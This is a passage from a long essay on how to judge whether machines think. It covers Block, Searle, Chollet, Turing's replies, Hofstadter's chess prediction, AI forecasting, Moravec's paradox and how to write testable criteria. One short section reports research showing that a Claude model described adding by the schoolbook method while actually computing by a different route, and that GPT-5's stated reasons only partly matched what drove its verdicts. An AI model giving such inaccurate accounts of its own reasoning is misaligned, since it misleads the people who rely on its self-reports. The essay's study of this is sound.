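So whether two results are "the same" always depends on an examiner, who looks for some things and ignores others. That isn't a flaw if the criterion specifies the examiner and what counts as a difference. For example, dense punctuation in an answer about irony is good evidence that a machine wrote it, but hardly evidence that the answer misses the irony.

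### Same method

Two systems can produce the same answers in very different ways. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) criticises AI researchers for regularly concluding from a good score that a model reasons or understands, without examining how the model produced it. He compares them to the behaviourist psychologists of the early twentieth century, who studied only observable behaviour and so had no way to investigate how a mind works.

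The philosopher Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to show that outside observation could never be enough. The argument, from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, goes like this:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people can type in an hour.
2. A vast team with a vast grant could, in principle, list every one of them in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin exactly as this one has, picks one at random, and prints its next line.
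4. This machine would reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator typed.
5. It would still have, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every reply in advance.

Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the replies come about.

One could object that the same is true of any machine, since people design them all. Block answers that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents worked hard to develop it. But when the lookup machine makes a pun, someone on the team had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation.

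Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which we normally judge from behaviour. Block replies with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He appears to play brilliantly, but everybody stops being impressed once they learn how he does it. Our ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows for misleading performances. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows it isn't intelligent.

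No real machine could pass a long, free-ranging test using Block's table, because the table would be too large. If the interrogator chooses among just 1,000 possible sentences at each of 50 turns, the table needs replies for 1,000^50, or 10^150, different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block's argument still stands, because it only requires the machine to be conceivable. But when a real machine passes such a test, that is good evidence that it uses something better than a table. The practical danger is a much smaller table, such as a model's memory of the answers to one particular exam.

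Block accepts that a machine could think without doing it the way we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He writes that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out only one kind of process, looking up stored answers.

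John Searle's Chinese room rules out far more. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him a story in Chinese and questions about it. He matches the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, which make answers as good as a native speaker's. The steps are:

1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
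2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. Nothing in the story depends on which program it is, so no program is enough by itself.

Most critics of the argument attack the step from the man to the program. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

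This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Every brick in a house may be light enough to carry, although the house is not. Similarly, the man could fail to understand Chinese while something going on in his head does understand it. Searle finds this absurd and says that nobody has given an independent reason to believe it. The only reason given is that the man's answers in Chinese are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. But Searle needs a reason too, and he mostly relies on readers to share his sense that the idea is silly.

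Others would connect the program to cameras and limbs, or have it simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds to both by putting the man in the program's place. In the robot, the man doesn't know that some of the meaningless symbols he receives come from a camera. In the brain simulation, he opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, one for each connection between nerve cells. Another reply is that we also judge other people's understanding by their behaviour. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do.

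Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial copy with the same causal powers would think too. He claims only that running a program is never sufficient for thinking. His argument assumes from the start that the program answers perfectly, so no test result, however good, can count against it, and by the rule about evidence in the previous section, no bad result can count in its favour. Someone who relies on the Chinese room therefore can't consistently cite a chatbot's mistakes as proof that it lacks understanding.

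People who think the process matters, but don't think all programs are alike, need evidence from inside the system. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traces how one of those models adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates roughly how large the answer will be, while the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

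So the model wasn't just looking up the sum, but it also wasn't using the method it described. Its explanation resembles what people write about addition, as one would expect from a system trained on people's writing. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this gap without looking inside the model. They compared the reasons GPT-5 gave for its verdicts with the features of the text that predicted those verdicts, and the two matched only in part. The human judges did worse at the task but were better at identifying what guided their verdicts. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it uses a human method, and using a different method isn't evidence that it can't add.

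### Same learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the field had been measuring skill at particular tasks when it should have been measuring intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people play a new card game equally well, but one needed ten hands to learn it and the other ten thousand. They would score the same in a tournament, even though the first learned far more efficiently, which is the difference Chollet wanted to measure.

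His full definition is mathematical. For a single task, leaving out several refinements, it comes to

efficiency ≈ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

"Difficulty of generalising" means how far the task differs from what the system has already met. The denominator is the task-relevant information that the system had built in or picked up in practice. Developers can increase a system's skill by adding built-in rules or training data, which raises its score on the task but also raises the denominator, so its efficiency does not go up. Block's lookup machine is the extreme case. It converses perfectly but has zero efficiency, because nothing anyone says to it is new.

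It is hard to decide what to count as prior learning. Steven Pinker's comparison of GPT-3 with a child counts the model's whole training as practice. But a trained model can also learn within a conversation, when a user explains an unfamiliar puzzle and gives three examples. An adult who learns the puzzle from the same examples can draw on decades of life and a brain shaped by evolution. The model will look like a very poor learner if we count all of its past and none of the adult's, and better than it should if we do the reverse. Chollet proposes stating explicitly what prior knowledge is assumed and limiting it to what people have from early childhood, such as a grasp of objects and small numbers. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles on that principle.

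A high score on a familiar exam is very weak evidence about whether a system can learn, and so is a low score on a task it had no chance to practise. A better test gives the system and a group of people the same new task and the same fixed amount of practice.

A definition like this can cover nonhuman learning. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) also treats intelligence as solving problems in ways that nobody trained the system for, and gives the example of tadpoles with eyes transplanted to their tails. The tadpoles learn to use what they see, even though the eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain and no tadpole in evolution had ever had such eyes. They have the kind of flexibility that Chollet values, but nobody would say that they think like humans.

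### Same experience

The demand that a thinking machine must also feel predates the imitation game. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. We couldn't be sure that other people think either, though in practice we assume they do.

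Konigsberg objects that we have much more evidence about people. When a woman says that she is in pain, we know that she has a nervous system like ours, that she learned the word as a child by being hurt, and that she belongs to a species in which pain helps survival. All of this supports what she says, and a language model's words have no such support. This is a fair objection to Turing's comparison, but it shows only that we lack this evidence for the machine, which is not evidence that the machine lacks experience.

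Behaviour is an especially poor guide to whether something has feelings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of people who feel pain but are too stoical ever to show it, and Block adds that a perfect actor could show pain without feeling any. Language models make the problem worse because their training text is full of people describing what it is like to fall in love or feel the wind on their faces. A model trained on that text would describe such experiences fluently whether or not it felt anything. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to tell the machine from a person.

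Looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter yet either, because researchers don't agree on what to look for. The right program might have experience if experience depends on how a system handles information, but no program alone will have it if it depends on the biology of brains, as Searle suspects. Showing that a system understands may not help to decide, since a system could have understanding without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects Searle's view that understanding and consciousness are linked can hold that a program creates understanding but not consciousness.

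### Performance, competence and two biases

Psychologists who study children and animals know that performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, can differ from competence, which is what they are able to do. A tired man who knows English well can still garble a sentence. The same difficulty affects all these comparisons between people and machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people often forget this when a machine makes a mistake that no person would make. The mistake may show that the machine lacks an ability, or only that the test put it under a constraint that people don't face. He recommended putting people and machines under the same constraints before drawing conclusions.

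His examples include images that look like static to people but that a computer labels, with great confidence, as a familiar object. When experimenters gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked, people guessed right more often than chance. They could see some of what the machine was responding to, though they would never normally have mentioned it. The images are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the computer sees nothing like what we see.

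GPT-4.5's results in the Turing test show how large the gap can be. Adding the persona roughly doubled the share of games in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human. A researcher who had tried only the short instructions would have reported that the model couldn't pass. Bergen said in that UC San Diego news report that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

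The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse. An enthusiast can explain away every failure by saying that the system has the ability but the test didn't bring it out, and a sceptic can explain away every success as performance without competence. Either claim is useful only if it comes with a prediction about what change to the test would reverse the result.

The two have opposite biases. Block saw both in human judges, who may be so chauvinist that they reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, and so liberal that they accept a mindless one because it is well made. Fluent language encourages the liberal mistake. The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that people now assume the reverse, that whatever is clearly said must be clearly thought.

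The chauvinist mistake is often to hold a machine to a standard that people fail. When GPT-4.5 played the imitation game with its persona, judges usually decided that it was the human and the real person was the machine. Those people can think, so losing the game doesn't show that a player can't.

The same bias can lead people to both underrate and overrate machines, as it did with the Finnish judges. They assumed that an AI couldn't write colloquial Finnish, so when it did, they took it for a person. In 23 of their judgments they gave casual language as a sign of a human author. Two of those judgments were right, 15 were wrong, and six were too unsure to count. Segersven and Henttonen attribute these errors to outdated beliefs about AI.

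### Sliding from one claim to another

Many arguments about goalposts start when one person makes a claim in one of the four senses and another answers in a different one. Suppose Anna says a model thinks because it passed the Turing test. Ben says it doesn't, because it only predicts the next word. Anna shows him that it adds numbers by a method of its own, and he says a child needs far less text to learn a language. She shows him a model that learns a new puzzle from three examples, and he says it doesn't feel anything.

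Everything Ben says may be true, but he hasn't conceded anything. Anna has answered him about results, then method, then learning, and each time he has moved to the next sense as though it had been the subject all along. If he said in 2015 that no machine would ever hold a convincing conversation, he should admit to her that he was wrong about that, whatever he thinks about feelings.

Anna can also slide from one meaning to another. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said he knew a person when he talked to one, and that it made no difference whether the speaker had a brain or a billion lines of code. His evidence was a conversation, which bears on results, but his conclusion was about experience. To connect them, he had to assume that only beings that feel can behave like LaMDA, and that assumption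 is in doubt for a system trained on human writing.

It helps to ask both of them to say which sense they mean. "It can't think" then becomes "it can't get the results that people get" or "it doesn't learn as quickly as people do". This makes it much easier to see whether a later remark replaces the claim or adds another. Jefferson demanded felt emotion a year before Turing published the rules of the game. A critic who has made that demand from the beginning can accept every figure in Jones and Bergen's table without changing position.

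## Inferring a limit from a failure of imagination

In 1637 René Descartes predicted that someone might build a machine that uttered words, and even cried out when touched in a certain spot, but that it could never adapt its replies to whatever people said to it, "as even the most stupid men can do". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), points out that the machines Descartes admired were clockwork figures. Descartes could tell that ten thousand gears would not hold a conversation, but he could not take seriously the idea of a million gears spinning millions of times a second.

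Descartes was right that clockwork could not hold a conversation, but wrong that no machine could. To support the broader claim, he needed to know that nothing very unlike clockwork could do better, and he knew only that he couldn't picture it. The mistake is to treat a failure of imagination, being unable to picture how something could happen, as proof that it cannot happen.

### Three arguments with a hidden premise

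People make this mistake about machines in three ways, each of which depends on a premise that usually goes unsaid.

The argument for a limit:

1. I cannot see how a machine could do X.
2. If a machine could do X, I would be able to see how.
3. So no machine can do X.

The argument for a marker:

1. I cannot see how anything could do X without thinking.
2. If there were a way to do X without thinking, I would be able to see it.
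3. So whatever does X thinks.

The argument for arrival:

1. I cannot see what machines still lack.
2. If they lacked something, I would be able to see it.
3. So they lack nothing.

The conclusions of these arguments follow from their premises. The weak point is always the second premise, which assumes that the speaker knows the subject well enough to notice whatever is there.

Many bad markers of thinking began when someone knew of only one way to do a task, the way people do it, and concluded that doing the task was sufficient to show thinking. When a programmer finds another way, that conclusion no longer holds and the marker has to be dropped. This can look like moving the goalposts, but the mistake came earlier, when someone assumed that no other method existed because they didn't know of one. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" reasoned like this when it called it wildly implausible that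 word statistics could settle what "they" refers to. Blake Lemoine's argument about LaMDA was similar, but it was about feeling rather than thinking.

### Turing's replies

In his 1950 paper, Turing grouped some of the arguments for a limit as "arguments from various disabilities", in which the critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

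Turing said that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected they were generalizing, mostly without noticing, from the thousands of machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each had one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

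An argument from experience is better than a bare "I can't see how", because it has some data behind it, but the sample may not represent all machines. Turing traced many of the limitations people saw in machines to the tiny storage of the ones they knew, and said that complaining about a machine's lack of variety was just a way of saying that it couldn't store much. Experience with those machines is a poor guide to machines with far more storage. The same problem arises when someone judges all language models by a chatbot they tried once, a few years ago.

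Turing also noticed that describing how a machine might do one of these things didn't win doubters over. They thought the method "really rather base", since it was bound to be mechanical. So doubters who had taken the lack of a method as proof that machines couldn't do a task decided, once they were given one, that the task didn't count. Rodney Brooks's remark about intelligence losing its magic describes the same dismissal of a task once its method is known.

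Ada Lovelace made an older objection in the 1840s. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could originate anything, but he pointed out that this is different from having evidence that it couldn't. With enough storage and speed, the engine could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible. He thought this probably hadn't occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

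Another version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he worked out what to expect of them in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. But he thought the objection rested on the assumption that once we know a fact, we immediately know everything that follows from it, a mistake he said mathematicians and philosophers were especially prone to. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, for example, without learning who wins if both sides play perfectly. The assumption makes the second premise of the argument for a limit look safe, because it then seems to follow that if we know a machine's rules, we know what it can do.

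### Facts that nobody has found yet

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), distinguished two ways experts wrongly declare things impossible. In a failure of nerve, they have the necessary facts but won't accept what they imply. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic principles of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, experts reason correctly from what they know but don't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

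Clarke's main example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know what the stars are made of. Within half a century of Comte's death, astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off. Comte was wrong to say "never", but Clarke didn't blame him for failing to imagine the instrument, since nobody could have. Clarke also cites Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the structure of the atom and made fun of people who hoped to use its energy. Rutherford hadn't allowed for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Physicists produced one in Chicago five years after his death.

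We can correct a failure of nerve by pointing to the facts, but the facts that would correct a failure of imagination haven't been discovered yet, so a careful person can only leave some probability for discoveries they can't describe. Clarke's law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, suggests that this probability should be high. But he based the law on famous mistakes and didn't count the distinguished scientists who were right to call something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine.

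Dennett asked how we can tell a real proof of impossibility from a failure of imagination. He wrote that philosophers answer with more analysis, while AI researchers answer, "Build it and see." In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he described the philosophers' characteristic error as "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

In 1988 Dennett criticized Hilary Putnam, among others. Putnam thought that programming a machine with everything a sophisticated human judge knows would take researchers generations and was probably impossible, because there was too much to write down. Dennett replied that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat was already trying with a project called CYC, whose staff were entering millions of everyday facts by hand. Dennett admitted that most leading AI researchers thought as little of CYC as Putnam did, and said only that we would see.

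CYC never produced the general common sense that Lenat hoped for, so Putnam's doubts about that approach were reasonable. But Putnam had estimated only how much work it would take for people to write the knowledge down as formal statements. Language models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text during training, and nobody has to formalize it.

"Build it and see" can also prove only that something is possible, since a failed project shows just that one attempt failed. Dennett himself expected most scepticism about particular AI projects to turn out to be justified.

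In a parable called *Artificial Addition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues against drawing conclusions from one's own ignorance. It describes a world where people add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators can only look up sums that experts have typed in, for numbers up to a hundred. Philosophers there argue that calculators only simulate addition, and the best experts think it will be at least a century before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old. Readers know that addition is easy for a machine, so they can see that the experts have mistaken a gap in their own knowledge for a property of arithmetic. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, Yudkowsky says that a feeling of mystery is "a fact about our state of knowledge" and not about the thing itself.

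He drew a further moral that has held up less well. He thought the people in the parable had to find the missing insight before they could build a machine that really added. One of the opinions he presented as a mistake was that neural networks could learn arithmetic without their makers ever understanding how they did it. This is roughly what happened. The Claude model that adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths learned to do so in training, and Anthropic's researchers worked out its method afterwards. Yudkowsky couldn't see a way around the missing insight, and there was one. (Researchers did need some insight. As a later commenter on the parable noted, they had to find network structures that learned efficiently, because the simplest kind didn't scale well.)

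### Hofstadter's chess prediction

Douglas Hofstadter gave a clear example of the argument for a marker in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He wrote that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but that these programs would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. If you asked one for a game, it might say, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996, quotes the prediction and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979.

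Hofstadter's view was understandable. He regarded chess as a creative pursuit, like composing music, with no upper limit to excellence, and every great player had been a person. He couldn't see how anything could beat all of them without the rest of a human mind, so he concluded that nothing could.

Deep Blue had nothing like the rest of a human mind. Davis noted that it had no concept of a strategy or a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) and couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" It could only produce the next move, though its moves were extraordinarily good. It won the first game of the 1996 match but lost the match, then won the rematch in 1997.

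Anyone who still held Hofstadter's premise then had to conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. The philosopher Tim van Gelder partly supported this conclusion in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, where he said it would be surprising for a program that had defeated Kasparov to be "fundamentally stupid". It was surprising, but we can also doubt a premise when it leads to a surprising conclusion. Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate is, which is a good reason to doubt Hofstadter's premise.

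Hofstadter gave up the premise before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996 he told the New York Times, in a story that the Spokane newspaper reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now realized that it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could get around deep thinking in chess, just as people can fly without flapping wings. This was an honest revision because he said he had been wrong and gave a reason that anyone could check by looking at how Deep Blue worked.

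He then chose music, poetry and literature as new markers. He told the newspaper that chess lacks the emotional depth of music, which deals with mortality, resignation and joy. If a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, he would feel that this was "a terrible thing". We can't tell from this whether he would conclude that the computer had emotions. His reason for choosing music was again that he couldn't see how anything could produce it without a particular part of human life.

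In 1997 Hofstadter organized a series of public events on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity, described in Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*. By 2013 his complaint about chess had changed. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in the profile *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, objecting that the program had taught us nothing about how Kasparov sees a board. This is a fair point about method, but his 1979 prediction was about what a winning program would be able to do. In 2023 he told an interviewer that AI's progress was making some of his core beliefs about the world collapse.

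Davis defended Hofstadter in another way, saying the 1996 match proved him "profoundly right" about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. He added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this advantage, since a reasoner who can step back has far greater creative powers than one who can't. That may be true, but Kasparov's victory can't be evidence for it if his defeat the following year isn't evidence against it.

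### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists also made wrong predictions about computer chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years. Simon had helped write a program that imitated how grandmasters think by considering only a few promising moves. According to the Spokesman-Review story, he explained that he hadn't understood how much brute force would contribute.

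So Simon and Hofstadter made the same assumption. Both thought that a champion program would have to choose its moves rather as a person does. Simon expected programmers to manage this soon, while Hofstadter expected that nobody could manage it without building a whole mind. Neither of them foresaw a machine that would make up for poor judgement by examining an enormous number of positions. (Simon, unlike Hofstadter, was willing to say that Deep Blue was thinking, because it also discarded useless moves.)

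Simon made a much bolder forecast in 1965, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. They had some reason for confidence, because programs could already prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, which educated people find hard. Many researchers assumed that recognizing a cup or following a story would be simpler, because small children do both easily. They didn't know what the programs still lacked, so they assumed it wasn't much.

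Clarke had warned others about failures of imagination, but his own ample imagination didn't make him a reliable forecaster. In a talk from about 1970, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. He also expected home consoles that would let people read newspapers from all over the world, which was roughly right, if too early. But he suggested that the housewife of 2001 might have a specially bred animal servant, perhaps based on the chimpanzee. Whether someone can picture something is weak evidence of whether it will happen.

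### What studies of predictions found

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put the date between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts' predictions and to older ones that had already failed. This suggests that forecasters had little information about the date, though it doesn't show that the later predictions were wrong.

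A 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gives another reason to distrust the dates. It covered 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and together they gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening within about 45 years. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and together they put the 50 per cent point more than 120 years away. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The change of wording added more than 75 years to the estimate, which should not have happened if the researchers had been working from a model of how AI would progress.

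Stories about sceptics are even less reliable than these surveys, because people mostly retell the ones in which the sceptic was wrong. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that big inventions often seem decades away, even to leading experts, a few years before they arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. One reader of the essay objected on the website MetaFilter that AI had the opposite record, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

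The reader has a point, since Wright's and Fermi's doubts are famous because the things they doubted happened. Few people tell stories about those who said in 1965 that Simon was wrong. Fermi's figure may not have been a mistake either. About one in ten events given a 10 per cent chance should happen, so we would need his other forecasts to judge him.

AI researchers have also made predictions that failed. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that after Kasparov's victory in 1996 he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, when in fact it took one. But cautious predictions can also hold up. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one of them said that no program would reach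 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. Yudkowsky told the story in October 2017, so the two years ended by October 2019. Programs had reached 72.5 per cent that May, and they reached 90.1 per cent in November. The researcher was right, though perhaps only by months, and we can easily overlook this if we remember only that programs eventually passed the test.

### Moravec's paradox

The early optimists went wrong partly because they judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it felt to them. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is called Moravec's paradox.

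His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that we don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent and we do it badly, so it feels hard, even though it may not take much machinery. Minsky, whose own forecast had done poorly by then, made a related point in 1986: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

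If Moravec was right, his paradox helps explain both kinds of misplaced confidence. Chess seemed to require a whole mind because playing it well takes conscious effort, and vision didn't seem like an obstacle because people see without conscious effort.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. To test it, we would need a fair sample of tasks, and researchers mostly talk about tasks that they find interesting. His examples fit into four groups:

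| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe; judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; identifying hit songs |

Soccer interests researchers because people prove that it can be done, and web search interests them because it is useful. Nobody gets excited about a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and serious researchers tend to avoid problems where nobody makes progress. If we leave out both kinds of problem, the remaining tasks make it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

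Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be recent, but it could depend on all the older skills. If so, a machine couldn't be given reasoning without them. He notes that the 1970s reasoning programs Moravec praised worked only in tiny artificial worlds. Computer vision, long a standard example of a task that is hard for machines, improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement already existed when Moravec published his book.

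Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The weaker claim is enough to undermine arguments from imagination. It also means we can infer little about what machines will do next from how hard people find a task, whereas if difficulty really were reversed, we could predict their progress by asking what people find hardest.

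### How much puzzlement is worth

An expert's failure to see how to do something is still some evidence that it can't be done. The evidence is stronger if experts usually see a way when there is one.

Suppose we think it equally likely that X will and will not be possible soon. Suppose also that when something will soon be possible, experts can't see a route to it in 80 per cent of cases, because the key idea usually comes late. When it won't be possible soon, they can't see a route in 95 per cent of cases. (In the other 5 per cent they see a route that leads nowhere.) If the experts now tell us that they see no route, Bayes' rule gives

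P(possible soon | no route seen) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.400 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46.

The experts' puzzlement lowered the probability only from 0.50 to 0.46, because they would probably have been puzzled in either case. If they had seen a route, the probability would have risen, on the same figures, to 0.10 / 0.125, or 0.80. An expert who can see how to do something therefore deserves much more attention than one who can't.

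These percentages are invented, and reasonable figures would differ between fields. If experienced locksmiths can't see how to open a certain lock in under an hour, there probably isn't a way, because locksmiths know the available methods well. If experts would miss a real route only 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, their puzzlement lowers the probability that a route exists from 0.50 to about 0.17. Anyone arguing from puzzlement therefore needs to show that their field is good at predicting breakthroughs, which AI researchers would find hard to do.

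Asking more experts helps less than we might hope. With the original figures, ten puzzled experts would bring the probability down to about 0.15 if their opinions were independent. But experts in one field read the same papers and try the same methods, so they tend to be puzzled for the same reason. If they are all missing the same idea, asking the other nine adds almost no evidence beyond what the first provided.

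### Better grounds for a limit

Sometimes there are good reasons to say that a machine can't do something, and the best is a proof. In the 1930s Turing and other logicians proved that no computer, even with unlimited storage and time, can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about what a given machine will eventually do. For each computer there is at least one such question that it answers wrongly or never answers. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine, and it will hold for any future machine of that kind.

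Some people took this as proof that minds are superior to machines. Turing replied that they had shown that each machine has limits but had only asserted that the human intellect has none, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that finding a question one machine gets wrong doesn't prove superiority over all machines, because another machine might answer it correctly.

Computer scientists have shown that thousands of practical problems are "NP-complete", which means that a fast method for solving any one of them exactly, in every case, would also give a fast method for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe that none exists. Narayanan cites this as a strong mathematical reason to expect such problems to stay hard for AI. But the same reason applies to people, and it doesn't rule out finding answers that are nearly right, which is what researchers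 usually look for instead.

Another good reason is a limit on resources, if someone has calculated it. Ned Block's table of stored conversations would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so no real machine can converse that way. Such a calculation rules out one method, but someone may find another that needs less, as happened with Putnam's list of everyday facts. The resource may also become cheaper. Moravec estimated how much computing power a human-like machine would need, and in 1988 he forecast what that power would cost by the 2030s. The writer Gwern calls that forecast "remarkably accurate". Moravec was extending a trend he could measure. A correct forecast about hardware doesn't show that the hardware is enough for a mind, but other people could check the forecast year by year.

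We can also show that a particular system lacks something the task requires. A chatbot without a clock or any other source of the date can't reliably tell you what day it is, however clever it is. That is a real limit, and the chatbot's makers can remove it by adding a clock. Deep Blue likewise had no way to answer questions about chess in words, but we can't conclude anything about other programs from that.

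A claim that machines in general lack something needs more support, and it helps if the claim also predicts where they will succeed. Narayanan suggests one based on feedback. Chess programs improve by playing millions of games and finding out at once who won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate verdicts on them. If this holds machines back, they should improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, and much more slowly where only an experienced person can judge. Someone who says only that they can't imagine a machine doing legal work, or original research, as people said of language models in 2025, hasn't predicted which will come first.

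## How to write a criterion before the result is known

A prediction about AI has to specify more than a task if others are to check it. Suppose a critic writes in 2026 that no AI will produce a good novel by 2030, and in 2029 an AI-drafted novel wins a small prize. The critic might object that an editor rewrote half of it, or that the company generated ten thousand drafts and submitted the best one. Both objections may be fair, but the critic raised them only after the result, so nobody can tell whether they were always part of the standard.

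A binding criterion deals with such objections beforehand. It needs the following parts, each of which prevents a familiar complaint.

| Part | What to write down | Complaint it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability in question, and whether it concerns results, method, learning or experience | "It did the task, but it doesn't feel anything" |
| Force of a success | Whether success proves the ability or only counts as evidence for it | "That was only ever a minimum requirement" |
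| Task | What the system receives, what it must produce, and who picks the examples | "Those were the easy ones" |
| Threshold | The score or error rate that counts as success | "It still makes mistakes" |
| Human comparison | Which people, with how much time and which tools | "Most people can't do that either" |
| Help and money | How much human guidance, extra software and computing the system may use | "A person did the hard part" |
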